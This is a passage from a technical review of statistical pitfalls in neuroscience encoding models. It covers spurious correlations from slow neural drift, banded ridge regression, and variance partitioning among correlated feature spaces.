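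Real recordings gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein regressed the recorded activity on action values from simulated sessions, which the animals had never experienced. The analysis classified as "action-value neurons" 36% of cells from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43% from the ventral striatum and a neighbouring structure in rats. Doubling the number of blocks did not help, because the significance test treats trials as independent. The weight needed for significance shrinks as trials accumulate, while a drifting neuron keeps producing large weights by chance.

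### Why unrelated slow signals correlate

Two signals that each rise or fall steadily through a session will have a correlation of +1 or −1, even if their causes are unrelated. If a neuron's rate changes only twice in a session of 200 trials, the trials provide only about three independent samples. A test that treats them as 200 will greatly overstate the significance of a correlation. The statistician Udny Yule named these "nonsense correlations" in 1926, using the example of mortality and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recounts a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

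Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly changing neurons over 200 trials, along with two kinds of behavioural variable unrelated to the neurons' activity. One switched between two states in blocks, and the other drifted continuously, as running speed might. For both variables, an ordinary regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations.

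Cross-validation didn't solve the problem, because a chance relationship between slow signals often persists into the held-out trials. With random folds, the neurons predicted held-out behaviour better than a constant guess in every simulation. With contiguous folds, this still happened in 54% of simulations for the block variable and 92% for the continuous one. Fitting only on earlier trials and predicting later ones lowered the figures to 1% and 61%. So contiguous splits are not enough for a drifting neuron, although they removed much of the false advantage in the language-model comparisons.

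Harris defines a genuine correlation as one that holds across repeats of the whole session. The best control follows from this definition. If the experimenter generated the blocks at random, a computer can use the same rule to generate hundreds of other block sequences, called pseudosessions. The researcher refits the model to each one and checks whether the neurons predict the real sequence better than nearly all the pseudosessions. The neural recording is the same in every fit, so drift in it can't explain a better prediction of the real sequence.

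This doesn't work for variables that the animal controls. For those, a researcher can pair each session's neural activity with behaviour from other sessions and check whether the true pairing predicts best. Harris puts the minimum at five sessions, which allow 120 pairings. However, if recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from day to day, the true pairing may predict best for that reason. Some experiments fall between the two cases because the stimuli depend on what the animal did earlier. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes an exact randomisation test for these.

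With only one session, a researcher can shift one signal in time. The linear shift test takes the middle stretch of the behaviour and compares it with the neural activity from the same trials and from windows up to N trials earlier or later. With N = 19, the unshifted window must be more strongly related to the behaviour than all 38 shifted ones to be significant at the 5% level. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) proves that this happens by chance at most 1 time in 20. The bound is 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 39 because neighbouring windows resemble each other. The proof requires one of the signals to be stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over the session. In the paper's simulations, the test raised a false alarm in under 3% of cases and found a real relationship in 100% of cases for the block variable and 89% for the continuous one.

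Many researchers use a circular shift instead, which moves the end of the recording to the beginning to avoid discarding data. The sudden jump where the two ends meet makes the shifted neurons predict behaviour worse, so the real alignment looks special when it is not. Harris found many more false positives with this method. Phase randomisation, which keeps the strength of every frequency in the signal but scrambles their timing, also gave too many false positives.

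### Value or policy

Besides drift, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that the standard analysis can mistake neurons that represent the animal's policy, its probability of choosing each action, for action-value neurons. They simulated an animal that learns by adjusting its policy directly after each outcome, without computing action values. When they ran the standard analysis on simulated neurons that followed this policy, it classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The policy depends on the difference between the estimated values, so a policy neuron should correlate with both Q₁ and Q₂, in opposite directions. But spike counts are noisy, so often only one correlation reaches significance, and the analysis treats the other as absent. Adding the animal's choice to the regression barely helped, with 36% still misclassified.

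Their remedy begins with the experiment. Instead of running the reward probabilities in blocks, the researcher marks each of four pairs of probabilities with a colour and mixes them at random from trial to trial. After the animal has learned, the researcher regresses the spike counts on the sum and the difference of the true reward probabilities. If the two probabilities vary equally, the sum and difference are uncorrelated:

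Cov(Q₁ + Q₂, Q₁ − Q₂) = Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂) = 0

A policy neuron should follow only the difference, and an action-value neuron should follow both. In simulations, this test classified 32% of the action-value neurons, 5% of the policy neurons and 0.2% of the drifting neurons as action-value neurons. It rules out only these alternatives, so a neuron that responds to the ratio of the two values, for example, would need another test.

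Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed earlier recordings from the rat ventral striatum and ventral pallidum, comparing each neuron's relationship with the action values from its own session against its relationship with values from other sessions. The standard analysis had labelled 32% of the neurons as representing action values at the 1% significance level. Only 3.6% remained after the comparison, when two tests at that level would give about 2% by chance. They concluded that new experiments were needed to support the claim that these neurons represent action values.

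Controlling for drift is harder when testing whether one variable matters beyond another, as a forward search does at every step after the first. Suppose a neuron responds only to the animal's choices, and the choices follow the blocks. Block sequences swapped in from other sessions won't match the choices, so the real sequence predicts the neuron's activity best even though the neuron doesn't respond to the blocks themselves. Harris describes an approximate test that compares sessions in pairs. It removes from the neural activity everything that the choices from either session could predict linearly, then checks whether the remainder fits the blocks of its own session better than those of the other.

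### The reply

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), Shin, Jang and colleagues, who had previously reported action-value neurons, reanalysed their own recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats and three areas in three monkeys. They first tested four controls on simulated neurons with no relationship to value: session permutation, pseudosessions and two forms of phase randomisation. All four gave about 5% false positives, the intended rate, while the ordinary regression test gave more than 10%.

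In the rat recordings, tests using pseudosessions and both forms of phase randomisation detected significantly more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation detected fewer, but still more than chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation is too strict for their task. The better option switched sides at every block and all blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the action values in one session resembled those in another, or their mirror image. A neuron that truly followed value would therefore also correlate with action values from other sessions.

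Shin and colleagues prefer phase randomisation, which Harris found unsafe, probably because they simulated noise differently. They made each trial's firing rate depend on the previous trial's, with the same statistics throughout the session. Harris's simulated neurons also shifted to a new firing rate at random times, over a few dozen trials, and stayed there. Reviewers of an early draft by Shin and colleagues, whose reports were published with the paper, objected that the simulated neurons matched the real ones only in how consecutive trials were related. The evidence for action-value signals is therefore stronger where session permutation also found them. The reanalysis doesn't overturn the earlier negative result, which came from different recordings.

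*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons of mice.

As for policy, Shin and colleagues found that many action-value neurons also responded to the sum of the two action values, Q₁ and Q₂, to their difference, or to both. Their reviewers doubted that anyone could separate these variables. Q₁ equals half the sum plus half the difference, so a neuron that follows Q₁ alone can also be described as following both. A least-squares regression on Q₁ and Q₂ makes exactly the same predictions as one on their sum and difference, so their held-out scores are identical. A researcher who prefers one description needs another reason, such as an assumption that each neuron responds to a single variable.

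## Giving each feature space its own penalty

Rescaling or recombining features does not change the predictions of a least-squares fit, so two action values predict a neuron exactly as well as their sum and difference do. It does change a ridge fit, because the ridge penalty depends on the size of the weights, which depends on the units of the features. When a researcher joins several feature spaces in one model, a single penalty can therefore penalize some much more heavily than others.

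### What a single penalty does

When features are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero, ridge regression shrinks each weight to a fraction s/(s + λ) of its least-squares value, where s is the feature's sum of squares. If two such features each have 100 samples and a variance of one, s is 100 for both, and a penalty of λ = 10 keeps 100/110, or 91%, of each weight. If the second feature is then recorded in centimetres instead of millimetres, its values become ten times smaller and its s falls to 1. The feature carries the same information, and least squares would compensate with a weight ten times larger. Ridge regression with λ = 10 keeps only 1/11, or 9%, of that larger weight, so the feature almost drops out of the prediction. Giving the second feature its own penalty of λ = 0.1 brings the fraction back to 1/1.1, or 91%.

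Standardising every column removes differences in units but not in the number of columns. Suppose one space holds a useful signal in a single column, and another holds an equally useful signal in 100 identical columns. Each of the 100 columns needs only a hundredth of the weight, so the sum of their squared weights is a hundred times smaller. With λ = 1,000, the model keeps 9% of the first signal and 91% of the second.

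Feghhi and colleagues faced this problem when they combined five numbers for sentence length and position with 1,600 GPT2-XL activations in one model, so they gave the small spaces their own penalty. With a single penalty, the joint model might have underused the five numbers and scored too low, which would have made GPT2-XL seem to add less than it did.

The best penalty also depends on how well a space predicts. A space unrelated to the responses needs a very large penalty, and a strongly predictive one needs a small penalty. A single penalty set between the two shrinks real effects and still lets in noise. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* adds that spaces also need different penalties because they differ in how strongly their features correlate and how many of their values are zero.

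### One penalty per space

Banded ridge regression fits all the spaces together and minimises

‖y − X₁b₁ − … − Xₘbₘ‖² + λ₁‖b₁‖² + … + λₘ‖bₘ‖²

where Xᵢ holds the features of space i, bᵢ holds their weights and m is the number of spaces. The solution is b = (XᵀX + D)⁻¹Xᵀy. D is a diagonal matrix that repeats λ₁ once for every column of the first space, then λ₂ for every column of the second, and so on. These bands of equal values give the method its name, though statisticians also call it group-regularized ridge regression.

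A change of variables turns the problem into ordinary ridge regression. Let Zᵢ = Xᵢ/√λᵢ and cᵢ = √λᵢ bᵢ. Then Zᵢcᵢ = Xᵢbᵢ, so the predictions stay the same, and ‖cᵢ‖² = λᵢ‖bᵢ‖², so the objective becomes

‖y − Zc‖² + ‖c‖²

which is ridge regression with a penalty of 1. In the example above, the two columns' sums of squares become 100/10 = 10 and 1/0.1 = 10, and both weights keep 10/11. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) fits its models this way. With two feature spaces and 18 candidate penalties for each, it tries all 324 combinations for every voxel and keeps the one that predicts the tuning data best.

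By the same algebra, rescaling a feature space before an ordinary ridge fit changes its penalty. Multiplying a space by 10 has the same effect as dividing its penalty by 100. Nunez-Elizalde (2018) points out in *Using multiple high-dimensional feature spaces to model brain activity* that many earlier studies transformed their features before a ridge fit, and so used unequal penalties without describing them as such.

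### Penalties as beliefs about the weights

A ridge penalty can also be read as a prior, a belief about the weights before seeing the data. Suppose the noise has variance σ², and each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. Given the data, the most probable weights are those that minimise

‖y − Xb‖²/σ² + ‖b‖²/v

Multiplying by σ² gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/v. Ordinary ridge regression therefore assumes that the weights of all the spaces are typically the same size. In *Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors*, Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant (2019) instead gave each space its own variance vᵢ, so that λᵢ = σ²/vᵢ. The penalties of 10 and 0.1 in the example amount to assuming that the second weight is typically ten times larger than the first, which is reasonable for a feature whose values are ten times smaller.

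A prior can also favour solutions in which certain weights rise and fall together. This general method is called Tikhonov regression, and banded ridge is a special case of it. Such a prior helps only where it roughly matches the true weights. In one test in his thesis, Nunez-Elizalde included each feature at ten delays and built a prior from the known shape of the BOLD response. In the 10,000 best-predicted voxels, the mean correlation between predicted and measured responses rose from 0.53 to 0.55. A prior that favoured smooth time courses lowered it to 0.45, and over all voxels ordinary ridge regression did best.

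Banded ridge avoids some of this risk by estimating the variances from the data. The thesis tested it on brain recordings of people watching natural movies. It used two feature spaces, one with 6,555 motion-energy features, which describe movement in each part of the picture by direction, speed and scale, and one with 1,705 features for the objects and actions in each scene. The joint model significantly predicted about 40,000 of about 230,000 voxels with separate penalties, and about 20,000 with a single penalty.

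The joint model also changed which feature space explained a voxel's responses. In natural movies, certain objects go with certain kinds of motion. Vehicles, for example, might often move left or right across the lower part of the picture. As a result, when each space was fitted alone, the category features predicted voxels in early visual cortex and the motion features predicted voxels in higher visual areas. In the joint banded model, most of this crossover disappeared. Motion energy explained responses in early areas and categories explained responses in higher areas, while both contributed in some voxels in between.

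### How tuning switches a space off

Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain this result as a form of selection. If a space adds only noise, raising its penalty improves predictions on the tuning data, so cross-validation selects a penalty large enough to shrink the space's weights almost to zero. The same happens to a space that adds nothing beyond another one. Because each voxel has its own penalties, the selected spaces can differ between voxels.

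One simulation study generated responses from three feature spaces, A, B and C, and compared three models: ridge regression on the single best space, ridge regression on all three with one shared penalty, and banded ridge regression, which gives each space its own penalty.

| Simulated responses | Best single space | One penalty for all | Banded ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A predicts | Uses A | Loses accuracy to noise from B and C | Uses A |
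| A and B predict | Uses A only and misses B | Uses both, but loses accuracy to noise from C | Uses A and B |
| All predict, but B is a subset of A | Uses one space | Uses all three | Uses A and C |

They then fitted the three models to recordings of one person watching short films, with 22 feature spaces and 85,483 voxels. Banded ridge predicted held-out responses better than either alternative. To measure how many spaces each voxel's model really used, they split its explained variance into one share per space (by the product measure) and calculated

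effective number of spaces = exp(−Σ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the share of space i and the shares add up to 1. Two equal shares give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. Among voxels with R² above 0.05, ridge regression with one penalty used between 2.4 and 10.3 spaces, and banded ridge between 1.0 and 3.7 (5th to 95th percentiles).

The better predictions are stronger evidence that the model kept the right spaces, because they show that the discarded spaces added more noise than signal. The smaller number of spaces doesn't prove this on its own, since nobody knows which spaces are right for a real voxel.

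Selection also matters when the feature spaces are successive layers of one artificial network. Many studies label each voxel with the number of the layer that predicts it best, but neighbouring layers are so similar that a tiny difference in score can change the label. Dupré la Tour and colleagues instead averaged the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's share of the explained variance, using seven layers of the image network AlexNet and about 73,000 voxels. This gave a smoother map of the cortex. With a single penalty, however, the model for every voxel used nearly all the layers, which shifted the averages towards the middle of the network. Banded ridge used fewer layers for almost every voxel and reduced this bias.

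### The group lasso and multiple-kernel learning

Statisticians had other ways to select whole groups of features. The group lasso minimises

‖y − Xb‖² + λ(‖b₁‖ + … + ‖bₘ‖)

The group lasso penalizes the unsquared length of each feature space's weight vector. The slope of this penalty stays the same as the weights shrink, so it can set all of a space's weights to exactly zero. Ridge penalizes the squared length, which is almost flat near zero, so a finite ridge penalty shrinks a useless space's weights but doesn't make them exactly zero.

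Banded ridge is closely related to the squared group lasso. Its penalties can be written as λᵢ = μ/γᵢ, where μ is an overall strength and the γᵢ are positive shares that add up to 1, so a space with a share near zero has a huge penalty. The total penalty is then μ Σ‖bᵢ‖²/γᵢ. For any given weights, this is smallest when the shares are proportional to the lengths ‖bᵢ‖, where it equals μ(‖b₁‖ + … + ‖bₘ‖)². With μ = 1 and lengths of 3 and 1, for example, the best shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the total penalty is 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16 = (3 + 1)². Choosing the shares together with the weights on the fitting data would therefore give the squared group lasso, whereas in banded ridge the researcher chooses the shares by how well the model predicts the tuning data.

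Multiple-kernel learning is another way to formulate the same model. A ridge model's predictions depend on the features only through the kernel K = XXᵀ, a table with one row and one column for each time point. With several feature spaces, the method adds their kernels, weighted by the shares γᵢ, so a space with a share near zero has almost no effect. The kernel form also takes much less computation when there are more features than time points. With ten delays, the movie model in Nunez-Elizalde's thesis had 82,600 columns but only 3,600 time points, so its kernel has about 13 million entries, compared with nearly 7 billion for XᵀX.

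### Searching for the penalties

Ordinary ridge regression is fast because a single decomposition of the features can be reused for every candidate penalty and every voxel. Banded ridge loses part of this advantage because changing the ratio between two penalties requires a new decomposition. A full grid search also grows exponentially with the number of feature spaces. With 18 candidate penalties per space, 22 spaces would need about 4 × 10²⁷ combinations.

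Dupré la Tour and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first is a random search:

1. Draw a random set of shares γ and add up the kernels with those weights.
2. Decompose the combined kernel once, then fit every voxel with each of about 20 values of the overall strength μ.
3. For each voxel, keep the shares and strength that have predicted the tuning data best so far.
4. Repeat with a new set of shares.

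They draw the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to 1. One of its settings determines whether a typical draw spreads the weight evenly or puts most of it on a few spaces, and they alternate between several values to cover both cases. The decomposition is the slow step, and the time it takes doesn't depend on the number of voxels. But the number of draws needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of spaces.

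The second method is gradient descent. For each voxel, it calculates how a small change in each penalty would affect the error on the tuning data, adjusts all the penalties in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. It works on the logarithms of the penalties, so that they stay positive and can change by many orders of magnitude. Adding feature spaces makes each step slower but doesn't require more steps. The amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of voxels.

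In a comparison on three fMRI data sets with 2, 4 and 22 feature spaces, random search was faster than gradient descent, even with 22 spaces. Both were several orders of magnitude faster than the search in the group's earlier software. But the distribution of the draws in random search biases the result towards certain shares, so Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend starting with random search and then refining the best-predicted voxels by gradient descent. Their software package, Himalaya, includes both methods, and studies still use it. For example, *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses it to fit social, descriptive and visual features of movies together.

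### Estimating the penalties without tuning data

Another approach takes the idea of a prior more literally and estimates each space's variance from the fitting data alone. Fuglsang, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring an EM-algorithm for banded regression in computational neuroscience*, do this with expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. Starting from a guess at the variances, the algorithm first calculates the most probable weights and the uncertainty that remains about each of them. It then updates the variance of each space:

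vᵢ ← (‖bᵢ‖² + uᵢ + 2c) / (pᵢ + 2c + 2)

Here uᵢ is the total remaining uncertainty about the space's weights, pᵢ is the number of its features, and c is a small constant that the researcher sets in advance. Apart from the constants, the new variance is the average squared weight plus the average uncertainty. A similar formula updates the noise variance, and the two steps repeat until the values settle. If a space has small weights, its variance falls, which shrinks the weights further in the next round. The constant c keeps the variance from reaching zero.

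Fuglsang and colleagues tested the algorithm on recordings of five people listening to music. They described the music with 10 genre labels and a 32-band spectrogram, and added 400 columns of random numbers. The algorithm predicted held-out responses better than ordinary ridge regression did in all five people, with an average gain in correlation of 0.03 to 0.06 among the 10,000 best-predicted voxels. They did not compare it with banded ridge with cross-validated penalties in this test, so the gain could come from having separate penalties rather than from how the algorithm estimates them.

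The random columns also showed a problem with ordinary ridge regression. Voxels with a clearer signal usually get a weaker penalty, and that penalty applied to the random columns too. As a result, the part of the prediction that came from random numbers varied most in auditory cortex, and a map of it would have suggested that auditory cortex responds to a feature that had nothing to do with the music. The pattern disappeared when each feature space had its own variance.

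In a simulation with recorded speech, only the sound spectrum drove the response, but the model also included phonetic features (the speech sounds), which correlate with the spectrum. Ordinary ridge regression gave the phonetic features a convincing but false response at a particular delay. The algorithm that gives each feature space its own penalty shrank this response almost to nothing. But when Fuglsang and colleagues left the spectrum out of an ordinary ridge model, the phonetic features showed a false response at every penalty they tried. Separate penalties can only correct how the model divides credit among the feature spaces it includes.

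The method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of features, which makes it slow for large spaces and many voxels. A faster version uses the same variances for all voxels, but then it can't select different spaces for different voxels.

### When two spaces are nearly identical

Selection breaks down when two spaces contain the same information. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are identical. The kernel of the banded model is then

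X₁X₁ᵀ/λ₁ + X₂X₂ᵀ/λ₂ = (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂) X₁X₁ᵀ

so the predictions depend only on 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂. Penalties of 10 and 10 give 0.2. So do penalties of 5 and infinity, or infinity and 5. The first pair uses both spaces equally and each of the others drops one of them, yet all three models make the same predictions and get the same score on any data. More data cannot help.

Nunez-Elizalde expected banded ridge to split the variance between two such spaces. In a fourth simulation by Dupré la Tour and colleagues, where A and B were identical, banded ridge kept both spaces in some repetitions and dropped one in others. The outcome can depend on the starting point of the gradient descent or the settings of the random search. Ordinary ridge regression split the variance equally every time.

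When two feature spaces are almost identical, like neighbouring layers of a network, noise in the tuning data can easily outweigh the small difference in their scores. If a voxel's model uses layer 4 and ignores layer 5, that doesn't show that the voxel represents only what is in layer 4. If the model is refitted without layer 4, and it uses layer 5 instead with barely any change in the held-out score, the data don't distinguish between the two layers. Averaging the layer numbers makes the choice between them matter less, since swapping layer 4 for layer 5 moves the average by one at most.

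### When there are many spaces and little data

Each penalty is one more quantity to estimate from noisy data. Fuglsang and colleagues warn that with few samples, cross-validated estimates of prediction accuracy vary a lot, and tuning many penalties to maximise them can overfit to noise in the tuning data. Nested cross-validation prevents this overfitting from inflating the final score, but the model can still keep a useless space or drop a useful one.

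A useless feature space can stay in the model even when the other spaces have their own penalty. When Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed two small passage experiments, they added the activations of an untrained GPT2-XL to a model of sentence length and position. Perfect selection would have ignored the activations and left the score unchanged, but the score fell in both experiments.

A banded model can also make the opposite mistake and shrink a real effect almost to zero. Fuglsang and colleagues simulated a response that depended on two unrelated features, with noise a hundred times as strong as the signal. With 512 samples and a very small c, their algorithm often shrank one of the two effects almost to zero, and occasionally both. A larger c made this less common. The simulated signal was extremely weak, but not very far from the passage data, where GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the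 variance. When a banded model drops a space in a noisy voxel, the space may still make a small contribution that the data are too weak to reveal.

The main remedy is to estimate fewer penalties. A researcher can merge feature spaces whose contributions don't need to be measured separately, or fit the average response of a region instead of each voxel, as in *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*. Fuglsang and colleagues suggest tuning only the constant c and letting the algorithm set the variances. *Reason to Play* (2026), a study of people learning video games in the scanner, uses up to four bands: one for the model under test and the others for key presses, elapsed time, and which game and level the person was playing. It also repeats the main analysis with ordinary ridge regression and without the three extra bands, and the main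 effects remain.

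## Dividing explained variance among correlated feature spaces

Two feature spaces can predict a voxel equally well because both predict the same part of its response, or because each predicts a part that the other misses. Comparing their separate scores with the score of a joint model fitted on both spaces distinguishes these cases. The joint score is barely higher than the separate scores in the first case and well above them in the second. Variance partitioning uses this difference to divide the explained variance into parts that only one space predicts and parts that several spaces could predict.

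### Unique and shared variance

Let R²(A) and R²(B) be the held-out scores of two separate models, and R²(A,B) the score of the joint model. Then

unique to A = R²(A,B) − R²(B)

unique to B = R²(A,B) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A,B)

Suppose Fourier power alone explains 20% of a voxel's variance, object categories alone explain 25%, and the two together explain 30%. Then 5% is unique to Fourier power, 10% is unique to categories, and either space could explain the remaining 15%. If the two together explained 45%, the shared part would be zero.

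With three spaces there are seven parts: one unique to each space, one for each pair, and one that all three share. The last is

R²(A) + R²(B) + R²(C) − R²(A,B) − R²(A,C) − R²(B,C) + R²(A,B,C)

Each of these seven scores has its own sampling error, so this part is hard to estimate precisely. Researchers apply the same arithmetic to other kinds of data. For example, *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* compared three models of scenes using seven regressions that predicted how differently a brain area responds to each pair of pictures.

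Dividing the variance among m spaces gives 2^m − 1 parts and requires fitting a model for every combination of spaces. Five spaces need 31 models, and the 22 spaces in the short-film study would need more than four million. Dupré la Tour and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond two or three spaces. A common shortcut is to calculate only the part unique to each space, which takes one full model plus one model leaving out each space in turn. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* (2021) did this with six models for five feature spaces describing spoken stories, and grouped all the variance that more than one space could explain into a single remainder.

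### Three descriptions of the same scenes

The best-known use of variance partitioning in vision concerns three cortical areas that respond more to pictures of places than of objects: the parahippocampal place area, the retrosplenial complex and the occipital place area. Some researchers had argued that these areas represent Fourier power, others distance or spatial layout, and others the categories of things in the scene. Most earlier experiments had used pictures chosen to vary strongly in the property under study. Lescroart and colleagues instead compared all three accounts on one broad set of photographs, using the three feature spaces described earlier.

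Four people each spent nearly five hours in the scanner looking at 1,386 photographs. The researchers fitted the models to responses to 1,260 of these, which each person saw twice, and tested them on the other 126, which each person saw 12 times. They used ordinary least squares, partly because a ridge penalty makes a variance partition harder to interpret. They also divided each voxel's scores by its noise ceiling.

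Each model on its own seemed to confirm the hypothesis it was based on. The scene areas responded more to distant scenes, more to buildings and landscapes than to people and animals, and, less consistently, more to horizontal and vertical edges than to oblique ones. But the category model also gave fruit and vegetables a positive weight in the primary visual cortex, which almost certainly doesn't represent them, probably because pictures of fruit differ in Fourier power from other pictures.

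The category model predicted best in the parahippocampal and occipital areas. In the retrosplenial complex, it predicted better than the Fourier power model but did not differ significantly from the distance model (p = 0.14). Its advantage was not reliable in every participant.

The partition separated the models clearly outside the scene areas. In the primary visual cortex, only Fourier power explained any unique variance, and in an area that responds to faces, only categories did. In the three scene areas, all three models shared most of the explained variance, and only the category model explained any unique variance.

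Lescroart and colleagues did not conclude from this that categories were the best model, even though categories predicted everything the other two spaces did and a little more. An earlier experiment had found that the parahippocampal area responds more strongly to horizontal and vertical edges even when the stimuli are simple shapes, which have no scene category or distance. Fourier power should therefore have explained some unique variance, but it explained none. Either the partition counted a real effect of Fourier power as shared, because Fourier power varies with distance and category in natural photographs, or the effect found with artificial stimuli doesn't carry over to photographs.

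They also checked the pictures from two studies that had supported the distance and layout accounts. Far scenes in both sets had more fine horizontal detail, possibly because of the thin line of the horizon, so Fourier power might explain those results too. They concluded that they had no good basis for favouring any of the three accounts.

Correlated features alone don't produce this much shared variance. The average absolute correlation between features from different spaces was only 0.11. To find out what else was needed, Lescroart and colleagues simulated 761 voxels using the real features and two sets of weights. Every model explained unique variance when the weights were partly random, but most of the variance was shared when the weights were those estimated from the real scene areas. The features that the scene areas responded to most also tended to occur together in photographs. "Sky",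 for example, correlated at 0.39 with the second-farthest distance range and at 0.27 with fine horizontal detail.

Some of these correlations exist in the world, and others come from the choice of pictures. "Fruit or vegetable" correlated at 0.39 with the closest distance range because 32 of the 62 pictures of fruit and vegetables were close-ups. A different set of pictures could remove that correlation and change how the variance is divided, without any change in the brain.

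### When shared variance is negative

Researchers usually draw a partition as a Venn diagram, with one circle for each feature space and the shared variance where the circles overlap. Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025), in *Variance explained by different model components*, object that explained variance doesn't behave like areas. The diagram comes from experiments with uncorrelated predictors, whose separate scores add up to the joint score. When predictors are correlated, the joint score can be lower than the sum, equal to it, or higher.

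Their example uses only two data points, with response Y = (1, 0) and predictors X₁ = (1/√2, 1/√2) and X₂ = (0, 1). X₁ is at 45° to Y and alone explains half its variance. X₂ is at right angles to Y and explains none. Together they predict Y perfectly, since Y = √2·X₁ − X₂. The shared variance is therefore 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which no overlap between circles can represent.

Statisticians call this suppression. X₁ contains the signal mixed with something irrelevant, and X₂ contains only the irrelevant part, so subtracting X₂ from X₁ leaves the signal.

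It's easy to imagine a case in the visual cortex. The size of an object's image on the retina depends on its real size and its distance, and on a logarithmic scale

log image size = log real size − log distance

Suppose a voxel responds only to real size, and real size and distance are uncorrelated in the photographs and have equal variance on this scale. Image size alone then explains half the variance in the voxel's response, distance alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The partition assigns 0.5 of unique variance to distance because the model needs distance to work out real size from image size. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the voxel responds to both image size and distance.

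Suppression can also go unnoticed, because the shared part is redundancy minus suppression. Suppose two predictors correlate with the response at 0.6 and 0.3 and with each other at 0.8. Their separate R² values are 0.36 and 0.09, and the joint R² is 0.45, the sum of the two, so the partition gives zero shared variance even though the predictors are strongly correlated. Xiang and colleagues show that this happens whenever the correlation between the predictors equals 2r₁r₂/(r₁² + r₂²), where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the response.

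They also calculate that suppression occurs in half of all possible combinations of the three correlations. The proportion of voxels with suppression may be different, because real features and responses aren't spread evenly over those combinations. In the scene areas, every pair of models had a substantial positive shared part. Since suppression between two spaces lowers the shared part, it can't explain away the overlap between models there, although the exact size of the overlap may be wrong.

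Suppression can raise the joint score, and with it the unique variance of a space that predicts little alone. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* compares one network with several alternatives and notes that its estimates of what the alternatives add are probably too high for this reason. Those estimates were already very small, so correcting them would only strengthen its conclusion that the alternatives add little. Suppression is a more serious problem for a researcher who wants to show that a space does add something.

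### Joint models that predict too badly

Negative parts can also result from overfitting. Adding features to a least-squares model never lowers R² on the fitting data, but it can lower R² on held-out data. If space A alone scores 0.20 on held-out data, B alone scores 0.15 and an overfitted joint model scores 0.18, the unique variance of B is −0.02. The estimate for A is also too low, since a better joint model would have reached at least 0.20.

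In *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024) used seven layers of AlexNet, with 1,024 features each, to predict brain recordings of people looking at thousands of photographs. Among the 2,000 best-predicted voxels, a joint ridge model with one penalty for all layers very often scored lower than the best single layer. Banded ridge should recover part of the loss.

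A negative score for one of the separate models also distorts the calculation. If B alone scores −0.05 and the joint model scores 0.10, the formula gives A a unique variance of 0.15, more than the joint model explains. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) sets negative scores to zero, a common practice, which would reduce A's unique variance in this example to 0.10. Setting a score to zero is reasonable when the model has failed to predict, but doing the same to a negative shared part may erase the only sign of suppression.

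Lin and colleagues propose stacking. They fit a separate ridge model to each feature space and use each model to predict held-out parts of the fitting data. They then average the predictions, using positive weights that add up to 1 and are chosen to best match the responses. In the best-predicted voxels, the stacked model always scored higher than the best single layer. In simulations with four correlated feature spaces, stacking usually estimated the unique variance of one space more accurately than the joint ridge model did, although the joint model sometimes predicted the responses better.

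Stacking has its own bias. Suppose a response is the sum of two unrelated signals of equal size, and each feature space captures one of them. Each space alone explains 50% of the variance, and a joint linear model explains 100%. Stacking can only average the two predictions, which gives an R² of 75%. The partition then shows 25% unique to each space and 25% shared, though the true shared variance is zero. Stacking also can't detect suppression. In the example of image size and distance, the distance model predicts only the mean, so averaging its predictions with those of the image size model can't improve on image size alone. Stacking therefore removes negative parts of the partition partly by excluding the models that would produce them.

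For the layers of a network, Lin and colleagues also replace the full set of combinations with two ordered series. The first starts with the lowest layer and adds higher layers until the stacked score reaches 95% of its maximum. The second starts with the top layer and adds lower ones. Together they give each voxel a range of layers, such as 2 to 5, so the researcher doesn't have to interpret the tiny unique variance of each layer next to its near-identical neighbours.

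### Comparing whole families of models

Xiang and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a component is present at all. They fit a family of models, one for each combination of the candidate components, and add up the evidence for all the models that include the component in question.

PcmPy's *Component inference and model families* works through an example with six stimuli, three objects in two colours each. A model can include any or none of three components (the object, the colour and the particular combination of the two), which gives eight models. The software calculates each model's log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under that model, and subtracts one for every component. It converts the results to probabilities, treating all eight models as equally likely beforehand. The probability that colour is present is the sum of the probabilities of the four models that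 include colour.

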